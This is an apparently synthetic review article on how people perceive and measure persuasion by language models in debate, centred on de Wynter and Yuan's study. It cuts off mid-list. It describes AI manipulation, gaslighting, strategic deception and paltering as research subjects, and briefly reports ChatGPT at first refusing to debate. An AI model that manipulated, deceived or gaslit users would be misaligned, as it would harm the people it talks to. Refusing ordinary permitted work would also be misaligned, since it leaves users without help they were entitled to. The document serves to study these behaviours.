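# How people perceive and respond to persuasive arguments from language models in conversation

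## Persuasive conversation with a language model and how reactions to it are measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can take a position in a conversation, respond to objections and try to change a person's mind. Researchers run experiments on these conversations to find out how much they change opinions, what causes the change, and whether people can tell what the model is doing. The persuader is the model or human trying to change a view, and the participant is the person whose view the researchers measure.

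In a hypothetical exchange, a participant argues that Britain should ban smartphones for children under six because screens ruin small children's attention. She says she has watched this happen to her nephew. The model, instructed to argue the opposite side, returns about 300 words in under a second. It writes that one child's case cannot show what phones do to children in general, that several kinds of screen use have no known link to attention, and that a ban would end video calls with grandparents. It asks whether she would ban those too. She has read about a third of this when she starts typing that calls are different. The model replies, again at once, that her objection must then be to unsupervised hours and not to phones, so she has already given up her case for a ban.

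In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) collected comments from volunteers who had debated OpenAI's models. The comments included versions of four complaints: that the model had found the volunteer's weak point, that it answered too fast, that it was manipulating them, and that it was lying.

### Persuasion, manipulation and lying

In their research review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) define the main terms as nested categories. Influence is any change that one party causes in another's beliefs or behaviour. Persuasion is influence that works through a person's own thinking and that the person could in principle resist, which rules out coercion. Rational persuasion is open argument from reasons and evidence. Manipulation works by deceiving people or exploiting their vulnerabilities instead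 of giving them reasons to weigh.

Other writers use "persuasion" only for rational persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, contrasts giving people reasons they can inspect and reject with deceiving them. The wider sense is more practical for experiments, because a persuader told to change someone's mind will probably use both fair and unfair methods, and some methods are borderline, such as Jones and Bergen's example of using facts selectively.

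By this standard, the model in the exchange was not manipulative when it challenged the participant's argument about the nephew, because a weak argument is not a vulnerability of the person who makes it. It would have been manipulative if it had detected her guilt about her own phone use and used that guilt to persuade her. She might feel manipulated in both cases, and researchers can measure this belief, called perceived manipulation, whether or not it is correct.

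Gaslighting is manipulation that leads people to distrust their own perception, memory or judgement. *Can a Large Language Model Be a Gaslighter?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user called Lucy says she always thought she played the flute for love of music, but may also have wanted validation. A Llama 2 model, speaking as a character, answers that "unresolved issues and unconscious motivations" may be at play. The reply encourages Lucy to doubt herself without offering any evidence about her. Losing a fair argument also makes people doubt themselves, so identifying gaslighting requires checking whether the model gave a participant grounds for the doubt, as well as whether she felt she had been wrong.

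Lying is harder to identify than inaccuracy. Under a definition that Jones and Bergen call one of the most widely accepted, a liar states something without believing it and intends the hearer to believe it. If the model's sentence about screens and attention is false, it is an inaccurate claim, but whether it is a lie depends on what the model believed and intended. Scholars disagree about whether a model can believe or intend anything. Some hold that models have the right kind of causal history with the world to count as having beliefs. Others hold that models learn patterns in the form of language and lack the contact with meaning that belief requires.

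Researchers can define deception without referring to mental states by counting any false or misleading output as deceptive. This definition is easy to apply, but it groups random errors with falsehoods that someone rewarded the system for producing. Jones and Bergen therefore distinguish strategic deception, in which a system can give true answers but gives false ones when its instructions or incentives favour them. Researchers can test for this by changing the incentive.

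There is also a kind of speaker who neither lies nor makes honest mistakes. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to truth: liars have to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, and bullshitters do not bother. *The Polite Liar* (2025) applies the idea to language models and argues that any process rewarded for sounding convincing, whatever its accuracy, fits Frankfurt's description without any intent behind it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) turns the idea into an index:

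$$BI = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_{p,y=1} - \mu_{p,y=0}}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here *p* is a score for the model's internal belief in a statement, and *y* is 1 when the model claims the statement is true and 0 when it claims the statement is false. The two μ terms are the average belief scores for statements claimed to be true and statements claimed to be false, σ is the spread of all the scores, and *q* is the share of statements the model claims are true. The correlation *r* is near 1 for an honest speaker, whose claims match its beliefs, and near −1 for a consistent liar, whose claims contradict them. The index is near 0 for both, and 1 for a speaker whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs. Using the index requires assuming that the internal score measures belief, so it does not settle the philosophical dispute.

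*Machine Bullshit* also covers paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead. If a model misled a participant only by paltering, a fact-checker would find no false statements in the conversation. A participant who then said "it lied to me" would be right that the model had misled her, even though its statements were true.

### How researchers measure a change of mind

Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people how much they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults gave these ratings before and after a chat of two to ten turns about a political opinion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) averaged agreement with three statements each time, so the score depends less on the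 wording of any one statement.

People's answers also change for reasons other than persuasion, so a before-and-after difference alone doesn't measure a persuasive effect. People may reconsider when they see the question again, or feel more agreeable after a pleasant chat. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore randomly assign some participants to an active control, a chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, the persuader argues for the statement "Parents, not the law, should decide whether under-sixes use smartphones".

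| Group (invented data) | Average agreement before | Average agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 40 | 52 |
| Active control | 40 | 43 |

Agreement rose by 12 points in the first group and by 3 in the group where nobody argued for anything. The persuasive effect is the difference, a shift of 9 percentage points (pp). This is an average, so it does not mean that 9% of people changed their minds. It would be the same if everybody moved by 9 points or if a quarter of them moved by 36 and the rest did not move. A participant who goes from 45 to 54 on the scale has changed sides, but one who goes from 10 to 19 is still firmly opposed. Simon compares a shift of about ten points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

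In practice, researchers fit a statistical model instead of simply subtracting. Hackenburg and colleagues' model predicts agreement after the conversation from agreement beforehand, the issue, the group and the number of earlier conversations the participant has had. It also adjusts for some persuaders and participants having generally higher or lower agreement scores than others. At least one concern remains even with an active control, because participants who have just been argued with for fifteen minutes can guess what the researchers hope to see, unlike those who chatted about a neutral topic.

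Participants usually also rate the persuader on matters such as how strong the arguments were, how much they learned, and whether the partner "lied or made things up". These partner ratings are quick to collect and easy to compare across thousands of people, but they cover only what the researchers thought to ask about. Free-text comments capture some of what the ratings miss, such as the remark "it tried to bully me" from one of de Wynter and Yuan's volunteers. Because these comments are optional, researchers can't tell from them how many participants thought a model lied but didn't write it down.

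Transcript coding analyzes the conversation itself. In de Wynter and Yuan's study, five professional annotators extracted the arguments from each debate and scored them, for instance on whether the reasons supported the conclusion and whether the speaker had addressed counterarguments. The annotators agreed closely on these scores, with a weighted kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their agreement on who had won the debate was only 0.41, so claims that rest on who won deserve some suspicion. Software can do part of the coding. Hackenburg and colleagues used a program to extract the fact-checkable claims from every persuader's message and check them by web search.

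### What the model did, what the person noticed, what changed the person's mind

A participant who complains that a model "answered too fast" is describing both the model's speed and her experience of it. Often she is also suggesting how the speed affected her opinion. Each of these claims needs different evidence. Server logs record reply times, but only the participant can report feeling rushed, through ratings and comments. Neither source can establish whether the speed changed her opinion. To test that, researchers have to slow the model down for a randomly chosen group and compare that group's opinion shifts with those of the other participants.

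People's ratings of a persuader are a poor guide to what it did. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues told a Claude model to raise money for charity using a single strategy, giving concrete facts about what donations achieve. Participants rated it above professional fundraisers on all seven strategies in the questionnaire. Its lead was largest, at 15.0 points, for helping them form a plan to act, compared with 10.3 points for the strategy it had been told to use. The model may have strayed from its instructions, but Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people who feel convinced give high ratings for every strategy.

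Debates show a similar gap, in that a debater can sound persuasive without winning on logic. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) staged 192 debates between humans and models on a UK political topic and gathered 9,702 crowdsourced pairwise judgements. Models dominated the resulting ranking. They did much worse, and humans stayed competitive, when a formal theory of argument was used to determine who had logically won. Such a theory can account only for the moves it defines, so this result doesn't settle who argued better.

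Participants' ratings of a conversation can also predict changes in their attitudes without predicting their actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), attitudes shifted more in the experimental conditions where participants said they had learned more (a correlation of 0.87 in the first study and 0.85 in the second). In the second study, the same ratings had no significant correlation with actions such as signing a petition (−0.16). Even the strong correlations don't show that learning changed people's attitudes, because people who have been persuaded may also feel that they learned a lot.

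### Why people misreport their own change of mind

A simpler method is to ask participants whether they changed their minds. De Wynter and Yuan did this, and 11% of those who debated a version of GPT-4 Turbo with a fixed set of permitted moves said yes. Simon reports a similar number, an average shift of around ten points, for the far larger experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, but it measures how far all participants moved on average rather than how many said they had changed their minds.

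The direct question can also produce answers that exaggerate change. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) begins with a 2017 poll about Roy Moore, a US Senate candidate who faced allegations of sexual misconduct. When asked how the allegations affected their support, 29% of the Alabama voters in the sample said they were *more* likely to vote for him. Graham and Coppock interpret this as voters using a question about change to say that they supported him anyway. To test this, they let a random part of their own samples state their position first, and the exaggeration fell substantially.

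Even people who try to answer carefully will struggle to say how much a conversation changed their attitude. They would have to compare their current attitude with the one they would have had without the conversation, which nobody can observe. Their memory of what they thought beforehand is a weak substitute. In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) had people read a text and then recall their earlier beliefs, and the recollections leaned towards their current beliefs. Someone who wrongly remembers having always held their current view will report no change. Faulty memory can therefore hide change, even though misuse of the question inflates reports of it. Wolfe and Williams studied reading, not conversation, but a live debate seems unlikely to make recall easier, and it gives people a motive to deny having lost.

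Listeners in de Wynter and Yuan's study rated their agreement before and after a debate, and also said whether their position had changed. Those who knew that at least one debater was an AI said in about a third of cases that it had, yet their ratings barely changed. The listeners were not necessarily mistaken, since each group had only five people and a five-point scale can miss a small shift. But the mismatch shows how much a conclusion can depend on which question researchers ask.

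### From parity with humans to an advantage

As of December 2025, the pooled evidence showed no clear difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was g = 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. If that spread were 25 points on a 0 to 100 scale, a g of 0.02 would be half a point. However, the results varied widely, and about 76% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance.

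Hölbling and colleagues searched for studies up to May 2025. The newest model they covered was Claude Sonnet 3.7, and five of the 12 comparisons used the older GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In seven of the 12, people read a single message instead of having a conversation. The outcomes ranged from support for a policy to ratings of how effective a message seemed, so the average combines changes in people's views with their impressions of persuasiveness. When the analysis included model, format and topic together, models did better relative to humans in conversation than with single messages. Format on its own made no significant difference, and they warn that 12 data points are too few for so many factors.

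Experiments that vary the format give firmer evidence that conversation matters. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, talking with GPT-4o shifted people's views 2.94 percentage points more than reading a 200-word message by the same model, a gain of 41%. With GPT-4.5, the gain was 3.60 points, or 52%. Human persuaders may also gain from live conversation, so these figures alone don't show that models are more persuasive than people. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two directly in live text conversations and found that newer models were more persuasive than expert humans, including world champion debaters.

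## What people said after debating a language model

Average shifts like these tell us little about what it is like to argue with a model. De Wynter and Yuan asked volunteers to choose a topic, debate a model on it in writing, and fill in a short survey with an optional comment box. They ran 28 debates against GPT-4 Turbo, whose instructions included a set of dialogue rules, and 10 against ordinary ChatGPT for comparison. ChatGPT reportedly ran on the same model at the time, with different instructions.

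None of the volunteers debated professionally, and each received £5. The researchers encouraged them to pick subjects they had strong opinions about. Some argued about whether cats are better than dogs, others about whether the UK should legalise cannabis or whether northerners have less class than southerners. All of them knew that their opponent was a language model set up for debating, and the researchers had warned them that it could sound very persuasive. The warning may have affected their comments, either by making them better at noticing what the model was doing or by giving them a ready explanation for the discomfort of losing.

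ChatGPT refused to debate at first, so the debates with it began with a line saying it was a bot helping the user get better at debate. That made it something like a coach, while GPT-4 Turbo had instructions to change the user's mind. Any difference between the two sets of debates could come from these purposes as well as from the dialogue rules.

### How the rule-based debater took a turn

The rules came from a formal scheme for educational debate that Yuan helped develop in 2008. It allows a player five kinds of move: assert a claim, ask whether a claim is true, challenge a claim by asking why, withdraw a claim, or demand that the other player resolve a contradiction. It also restricts replies, so a player who is asked whether a claim is true can only affirm it, deny it or decline to commit.

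In early tests the debater was too combative, sometimes questioning everything the user had said point by point, and the original rules didn't tell it enough about when to give in. De Wynter and Yuan therefore limited its questions and added rules for conceding. Suppose the participant in the smartphone example opens with her case for a ban. The final version of the debater would respond in these steps:

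1. It identifies the claim under debate, P, which here is "Britain should ban smartphones for children under six".
2. It writes down what it believes her position and her strategy to be. She supports P.
3. It takes the opposite position, not-P. It has to do this even if it knows of good grounds for both sides.
4. It picks a strategy from a fixed list. "Challenge", for example, means asking her to justify something she has said, such as that screens caused her nephew's trouble.
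5. It writes its reply. The notes from the earlier steps go into the history that it receives on the next turn.

If she later says that video calls with grandparents are fine, the debater can treat this as a contradiction and choose "Resolution", asking her to pick one of the two positions. It can also ask a neutral question, switch to another part of the argument, or double down on what it said before. If it runs out of good arguments, or she persuades it, it is supposed to write "I concede", which ends the debate. De Wynter and Yuan don't report how often the model conceded, so it is hard to tell whether the rule made much difference.

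Two other instructions are relevant to the complaints. The model was to be "honest and factual" and make nothing up, and it was to argue about the claim without getting personal about the user. Models don't always follow instructions, so the debater may still have been untruthful or personal, but these instructions make it less likely that any lying or bullying was intended.

### The complaints and the praise

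The volunteers' comments, with the number of people who made each kind, were as follows.

| Comment | Volunteers | Examples in their words |
|---|---|---|
| It went after weak points | Not counted | "very good at pursuing weaknesses in arguments" |
| It was lying | 3 | |
| It replied too fast | 2 | "hard to keep up" |
| It made them feel wrong, self-contradictory or bullied | 7 | "it makes me think I have to be wrong"; "it tried to bully me" |
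| It had human-like qualities | 12 | "it almost feels like an emotional reaction"; "may possibly be a good liar"; "irritating" |
| It was very hard to debate against, or very convincing | 6 | |
| It was very persuasive | 4 | |
| It helped them reflect on their own views | 3 | "did I consider that?" |
| It left them more confident in their own view | 3 | |

These counts overlap. As de Wynter and Yuan word it, the two people who found the replies too fast were also among the three who said the model was lying. Most of the counts combine comments on both debaters, so some complaints may be about ChatGPT, which had no dialogue rules. There were at most 38 volunteers, so three people are about 8% of the group and seven are about 18%. Comments were optional, so these are minimum figures.

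The remark about weaknesses reads more like a compliment than a complaint, since it appears alongside praise for the model's "good points". It also accurately describes the rule-based debater, which had instructions to look for claims it could challenge.

The charge of manipulation is harder to assess. One volunteer, who found the activity "fun and interesting", thought the model was trying to make them contradict themselves, or at least believe they had. De Wynter and Yuan discuss this comment and similar ones from six other people under the heading of gaslighting. But the debater's rules required it to point out contradictions and ask the user to choose. If the volunteer had said two incompatible things, pointing this out was normal for an educational debate. The complaint would be justified if the model had misquoted the volunteer and then demanded an explanation. The comment fits either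 case, and de Wynter and Yuan do not report comparing it with the transcript.

A fair argument could also have prompted the comment "it makes me think I have to be wrong". "It tried to bully me" is a more serious accusation. The instruction not to get personal is slight evidence against that, but a debater can be overbearing without commenting on the other person, for instance by challenging every sentence, as an earlier version of this debater did.

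One of the volunteers who couldn't keep up suspected from the length of the replies that the model was trying to disorient them. The published instructions include nothing about speed or length, so the volunteer was probably wrong about the motive, but may have been right that there was too much to read. The average response was 2,136 characters in the debates with dialogue rules and 1,888 in those with ChatGPT, or very roughly 350 and 310 words. The paper is unclear about these figures, because at one point de Wynter and Yuan attribute the difference to the volunteers' responses rather than the model's.

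No one has checked these transcripts to see whether the model lied. The annotators scored the reasoning in the debates, not the truth of the claims, so a speaker who invented a relevant statistic could have received full marks. De Wynter and Yuan promised to release their data, so someone could still fact-check the debates, as researchers have done for other persuasive conversations. The model's fixed role may also have helped make it seem dishonest. It had to oppose the user whatever information it had, and a volunteer could have sensed that it would have argued the other side just as readily. That can feel insincere, even though it isn't deception when everyone knows the roles.

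Much of the praise was for behaviour that other volunteers complained about. One person wrote that the "good follow up questions" had "encouraged me to interrogate why I feel the way I do". Those questions probably came from the same rules that others experienced as pressure. Another said that people they had debated "normally get emotional" and didn't offer arguments like these. A third thought the discussion became less polarised as the model "calibrated itself as the debate went on". Someone else called it "a great tool for those who want to be convinced", which de Wynter and Yuan treat as a warning.

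The volunteers also tended to treat the model as a person. Two called it "he", and one of them described it as "like a person–wrong, but won't give up easily". A couple tried to "hack" it by playing with its emotions. The researchers had asked the volunteers not to refer to their opponent as an AI, which may have encouraged this a little. Treating the model as a person matters for the complaints of bullying and lying, because people do these things on purpose, and somebody who already thinks of the model as "he" will easily assume a purpose. Four volunteers had also arrived wanting to win, or at least to "make it concede something", so part of the irritation may have been competitive frustration.

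### Ratings, concessions and changes of mind

Volunteers rated the rule-based debater above ChatGPT on all three five-point scales. It averaged 3.8 against ChatGPT's 3.2 for satisfaction with the debate, 3.4 against 3.0 for effectiveness at debating, and 3.8 against 3.1 for persuasiveness. These are fairly good scores for an opponent that some people accused of lying and bullying, and de Wynter and Yuan conclude that most found the interaction pleasant. The differences between the two debaters are much less certain, because in a group of ten, one person answering 5 instead of 1 raises the average by 0.4, which is the whole gap in effectiveness.

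People also conceded more often to the rule-based debater, in 10 of 28 debates compared with 1 of 10 against ChatGPT. These numbers are too small to rule out chance. If people were equally likely to concede to either debater, a split at least this unlikely would occur about 23% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

Some people also conceded without reporting a change of mind. Only about 3 of the 28 people who faced the rule-based debater (11%) said they had changed their minds, so at least seven conceded without reporting any change. Some may have accepted that they had lost the argument while still believing they were right. Others may just have wanted to stop, especially if they couldn't keep up with the replies. De Wynter and Yuan treat concessions as a form of dropping out, and use them to explain why the debates with dialogue rules were shorter, at an average of 10 turns against 12.

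### Figures that do not fit together

De Wynter and Yuan report that 3% of the people who debated ChatGPT changed their minds. There were 10 of these debates, so one person would be 10%, and 3% is impossible unless the calculation used some other number. It may have used all 38 volunteers, since one in 38 rounds to 3%, but this is a guess. If one person who debated ChatGPT changed their mind, the rate was 10%, practically the same as the 11% for the rule-based debater. If nobody did, the whole difference between the debaters is three people. The combined figure of 7% is also flawed because it is the midpoint of 3% and 11%, although the rule-based group was nearly three times as large.

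The win rates in De Wynter and Yuan's main results conflict more seriously with the ones they give when they examine the effect of the dialogue rules.

| Share of debates won by the human | Against ChatGPT | Against the rule-based debater |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' view, main results | 50% | 40% |
| Volunteers' view, analysis of the rules | 50% | 32% |
| Annotators' view, main results | 30% | 44% |
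| Annotators' view, analysis of the rules | 50% | 29% |

In both the main results and the later analysis, the volunteers felt they won less often against the rule-based debater. By the annotators' judgments, the dialogue rules made the model easier to beat in the main results but harder to beat in the later analysis. The later figures look a little more trustworthy, because 32% and 29% correspond to nine and eight debates out of 28, while 40% and 44% don't correspond to any whole number of debates. But this is weak evidence, and the annotators often disagreed with each other about who had won. The study doesn't reliably show that dialogue rules make a model a stronger debater.

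The 2025 abstract described the models as "often swaying the beliefs of participants and audiences alike". When de Wynter and Yuan published the work in the *Findings of ACL 2026*, the proceedings of a large computational linguistics conference, they wrote in the abstract that models "can sway" those beliefs. This more cautious claim better fits a result of three people out of 28. Neither abstract reports how many ChatGPT debaters changed their minds or which debater the annotators thought was stronger.

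In a larger study, *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 20 experienced debaters faced Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, in 100 formal debates of six turns each. Five independent raters judged every debate without knowing who the speakers were, and the model won 51.2% of the time. Raters generally scored it above the humans for clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same for convincingness, evidence and originality. An amateur who finds a model "very hard to debate against" may be reacting partly to this polish. Even so, most people would probably find it difficult to debate a model that matches experienced debaters on substance.

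The evidence is also dated. De Wynter and Yuan's debates used a version of GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, and the models that people argue with at the end of 2026 are far more capable. The comments are a useful list of reactions that people can have to a debating model, but a poor guide to how common those reactions are now.

### Whether other people make the same complaints

A much larger collection of comments comes from people who argued with a model about conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked US adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 then argued against it over three messages. In the standard version of the experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 100-point scale. The researchers then asked people whose belief had fallen what they had found persuasive, and everyone else why they had not been persuaded.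 GPT-4o sorted 1,058 of the answers into 15 categories of praise and criticism. These answers came from seven versions of the conversation, including one that the researchers presented as a debate and one in which they warned people that the AI would try to change their minds.

The praise was much like that from de Wynter and Yuan's volunteers, but the criticisms were different. People whose belief had fallen mostly credited facts, evidence and logic, and some liked that the model was patient or answered their points one by one. Unpersuaded people complained that it repeated familiar arguments, gave no sources, defended an "official story" or did not understand them. Some rejected any AI as a source. One said that talking to it felt like reading "words from a textbook", whereas one of the debating volunteers thought they saw an "emotional reaction".

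None of the 15 categories covers lying, manipulation or speed. The closest are perceived bias, distrust of AI, anger about the conversation, and mechanical or long-winded replies. Costello and colleagues drew up the categories after one of them read the answers and listed recurring themes, so many accusations of lying would probably have led to a separate category, though a few could have gone uncounted. The question was also about what was persuasive, so people had less reason to mention feeling rushed or bullied than if they had been invited to comment freely on the debate.

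Unlike de Wynter and Yuan's study, the same experiment makes it possible to check whether complaints change with what the model does. In another version, Costello and colleagues told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, and randomly assigned people to it. The model used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling.

| Comment | Model told to avoid evidence | Other versions |
|---|---|---|
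| Praised its facts or logic | 5.2% | 34.5% |
| Said it lacked evidence or sources | 18.1% | 7.3% |
| Said it was off topic or superficial | 24.1% | 4.3% |

Complaints about evidence and relevance therefore followed real changes in the model's behaviour, while complaints about bias, distrust and repetition stayed at about the same level. The survey may explain part of this pattern, because the evidence-free version persuaded fewer people and so more of them were asked what was wrong. But that can't easily explain why only some criticisms rose. It seems that people are fairly good at noticing when an argument has no evidence, and that accusations of bias depend more on what they already think of the source.

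Individual comments can still be wrong about what happened. Some people whose belief had not fallen said this was because the model already agreed with them, when it had argued against them. Excluding the evidence-free version, GPT-4o put 7.5% of the answers in this category, but the true number is likely lower because it sometimes misread the sentence "I agree with the AI".

Students also complained about pressure in a small study with an older model. Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had students discuss whether economic growth helps environmental protection. For 27 of them, a GPT-3.5 chatbot disagreed with whatever they said. Eight praised its logic and reasoning. Three called it pushy or rigid, and one of the three said this made it "hard to have a discussion" with the chatbot. The numbers are as small as de Wynter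 and Yuan's, but the mix of respect for the arguments and some resentment of the constant disagreement is familiar.

Two of the students complained that the chatbot changed sides, a complaint that de Wynter and Yuan do not report. One found it unreliable because it had switched to her view after a single question. Song and colleagues attribute this to the design, since a chatbot that must always disagree has to change position whenever the user does. The students were right that it had no stable view. The rule-based debater also had to take the opposite of whatever it judged the user's current claim to be, so it could in principle have changed sides too.

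Students trusted the disagreeing chatbot less than one that gave both sides, with average ratings of 4.56 and 5.49 on a seven-point scale. Yet 59% of them changed their stated position after talking to the disagreeing chatbot, compared with 31% for the balanced one. A move from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change, and the students stated their position to the chatbot itself while a researcher watched their shared screen. Some of these changes may therefore have been more like the concessions in de Wynter and Yuan's debates than lasting changes of mind.

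The closest match to "it tried to bully me" comes from outside debate. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) covers reactions to chatbots that give users feedback in different styles, some of it challenging. One person felt "offended and kinda upset like I was being shamed", and others called the chatbot "snarky", "crass" or "rude". These people were objecting to its tone, whereas de Wynter and Yuan's debater had instructions not to discuss the user. People can evidently feel attacked by a chatbot for different reasons, so a researcher can't tell from the word "bully" alone whether someone objected to the wording or the persistence.

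The complaint about speed does not come up again in any of these studies. One of Song and colleagues' students praised the chatbot's speed, writing that comprehensive answers "in a very short time" were great "when I need information quickly". She had been talking to the balanced chatbot, which was helping her think about the topic, not trying to beat her. Fast replies are convenient from an assistant, but it makes sense that they would be harder to bear from an opponent, who expects an answer to each one.

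Most people seem to enjoy discussing public issues with language models. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 4,088 US adults took part in a study of how these discussions affect people's views. The discussions lasted 10 minutes on average, longer than the study required, and 72% of participants rated theirs as enjoyable. Participants rated some models much more highly than others, but the models did not differ significantly in how they affected people's beliefs. A model that people find less pleasant to talk to may therefore influence them about as much as one they like.

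## How models target weaknesses in an argument or a person

One of de Wynter and Yuan's volunteers said, fairly specifically, that the model was good at pursuing weaknesses "in arguments". But "it went for my weaknesses" could mean at least three things, depending on what information the model used. An example is the participant who wants Britain to ban smartphones for children under six because of what she saw happen to her nephew.

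The model could attack a flaw in her argument by writing that the boy's parents may have given him a phone because he was already restless, so his poor attention doesn't show that the phone caused it. The same reply would apply to anyone who made that argument.

The model could respond to the reasons she has given. She is worried about attention, so it could describe research on screens and attention in small children, and leave out eyesight, cost and contact with strangers. It would give different evidence to someone who supported the ban because they were worried about strangers.

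The model could instead use facts about her. If it had survey data showing that she was 61 and voted Conservative, it might write that families should make these decisions without government interference. She never mentioned government interference, so the argument would rest on a guess, based on her politics, that it would appeal to her.

Targeting weaknesses in an argument and targeting weaknesses in a person overlap in practice, because pointing out a flaw in what someone has just said is also a way of answering her, and people reveal personal facts while they argue. Researchers can partly separate the two by controlling what the model knows about the person.

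### Attacking the argument

*Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) sorts replies in a debate into three types. A rebuttal gives evidence that a claim is false. An undercutter attacks the link between a reason and a conclusion. The reply about the restless nephew is an undercutter because it accepts that his attention is poor but denies that this is evidence about phones. A counterattack on character answers a personal attack with another one, such as "you're a liar".

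Calling someone a liar doesn't show that what they said was false, but it can still work on an audience. Gajewska and colleagues represent this with a simple formula:

$$\text{Accept}(A) = \text{LogicalStatus}(A) \times \text{Ethos}(X)$$

Ethos is 1 if *X*, the person making argument *A*, is credible and 0 if not, so even a good argument has no force if the speaker is discredited. For example, Donald Trump claimed in 2016 that Hillary Clinton lacked the stamina to be president. Clinton could rebut this by citing her record of official travel. She could also call Trump a corrupt liar, and if the audience agreed, his claim would lose its force even though she had said nothing about her stamina.

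The researchers took 97 exchanges from US presidential debates in which one candidate attacked another's character and the other replied. They had five models respond to the same attacks, in one condition as a generic debater and in the other as the candidate, using background information from Wikipedia.

| Who replied | Rebuttal | Undercutter | Counterattack on character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human candidates | 59% | 9% | 32% |
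| Models as generic debaters | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Models playing the candidate | 76% | 7% | 17% |

The generic debaters used undercutters about twice as often as the politicians and attacked character about half as often. This fits the impression that models target weak links in people's reasoning, but the rate varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 mini used undercutters in 27% of their replies, while Grok 4.1 used them in 5%, less than the politicians' 9%. The politicians' figure is based on only about nine replies. When the models played a candidate, they no longer used more undercutters than the politicians, so the result depends heavily on the model and its instructions.

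The labels are also somewhat uncertain. A human expert and two of the five models being tested, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1, classified the replies and settled disagreements by majority vote with human oversight. The expert's agreement with the two models was decent but far from perfect, with kappas of 0.62 and 0.63.

Presidential candidates are an unusual standard of comparison because they are fighting over who is fit for office. The models were also defending a politician against an insult, whereas de Wynter and Yuan's debater was challenging members of the public about cannabis or cats. The low rate of personal attacks is therefore only weak evidence about how models treat ordinary users. When the models did attack character, they were often crude. Grok, playing Trump, wrote "I embarrass losers who try to smear me". Gajewska and colleagues attribute the rarity of such attacks to safety training,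 but they didn't compare models with and without it.

Using more undercutters wouldn't make a model better at finding flaws. Belluzzo and colleagues' debates are a better test of quality, because raters scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 dimensions. Llama 3.1 405B had the sixth-highest average score of the 21 debaters, but its advantage over the humans was in presentation, and it only matched them on convincingness. A debater that was exceptionally good at exposing bad arguments would probably have scored higher on convincingness.

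The raters' own opinions tended to move towards the side they thought had won, regardless of whether it was the model or the human. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, so newer models may well be better at finding flaws. Newer models are certainly more persuasive, though Hackenburg and colleagues attribute their lead over expert humans mainly to the number of claims they make.

### Answering the reasons people give

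The best-known test of this approach involved conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier attempts to correct these beliefs had failed because the evidence wasn't compelling or specific enough. People can believe the same theory for different reasons, which a standard leaflet may not address. The researchers had 2,190 believers discuss their own version of a theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the evidence each person had given. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect persisted two months later.

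Refuting someone's reasons for a belief may not change the belief. The statement that people rated before and after the conversation often included the evidence they had cited, so someone could lower her rating because she accepted that one piece of evidence was wrong, while still thinking that the plot was real. In their 2026 experiments, Costello and colleagues had 164 people rate a version of their belief without the specific evidence. The effect persisted, so people seem to have come to doubt the theory itself.

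A model that has a person's reasons can apparently achieve much of its persuasive effect in one reply, without probing for weak points over several turns. In the second of these experiments, 364 people each received a single message from GPT-5.2 that responded to the reasons they had written down, and this was also persuasive.

However, none of the versions ignored people's reasons and gave them a generic case against the theory. The experiments show that replying to someone's stated reasons can change her mind, but not how much of the change comes from tailoring the reply, since a good general case might have worked nearly as well.

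Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared a single generic message with conversations in two GPT-4 experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on school education with 1,819. Some people read the message. Others had a six-turn conversation in which the model either argued directly with them or used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that encourages people to find their own reasons to change. The researchers expected both kinds of conversation to persuade more than the message, and motivational interviewing to persuade most. All three shifted attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and neither kind of conversation was clearly more persuasive than the message.

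These experiments could reliably detect differences of 2 points or more, so a smaller benefit could have gone unnoticed. The result also conflicts with the larger gains from conversation in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Those gains may come partly from the model having room to say more, so it is still unclear how much its ability to respond to what people say contributes.

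### Using facts about the person

The most widely cited evidence for personalisation comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They recruited 900 people in the US for 600 short debates and varied three things:

- The opponent was either GPT-4 or another participant.
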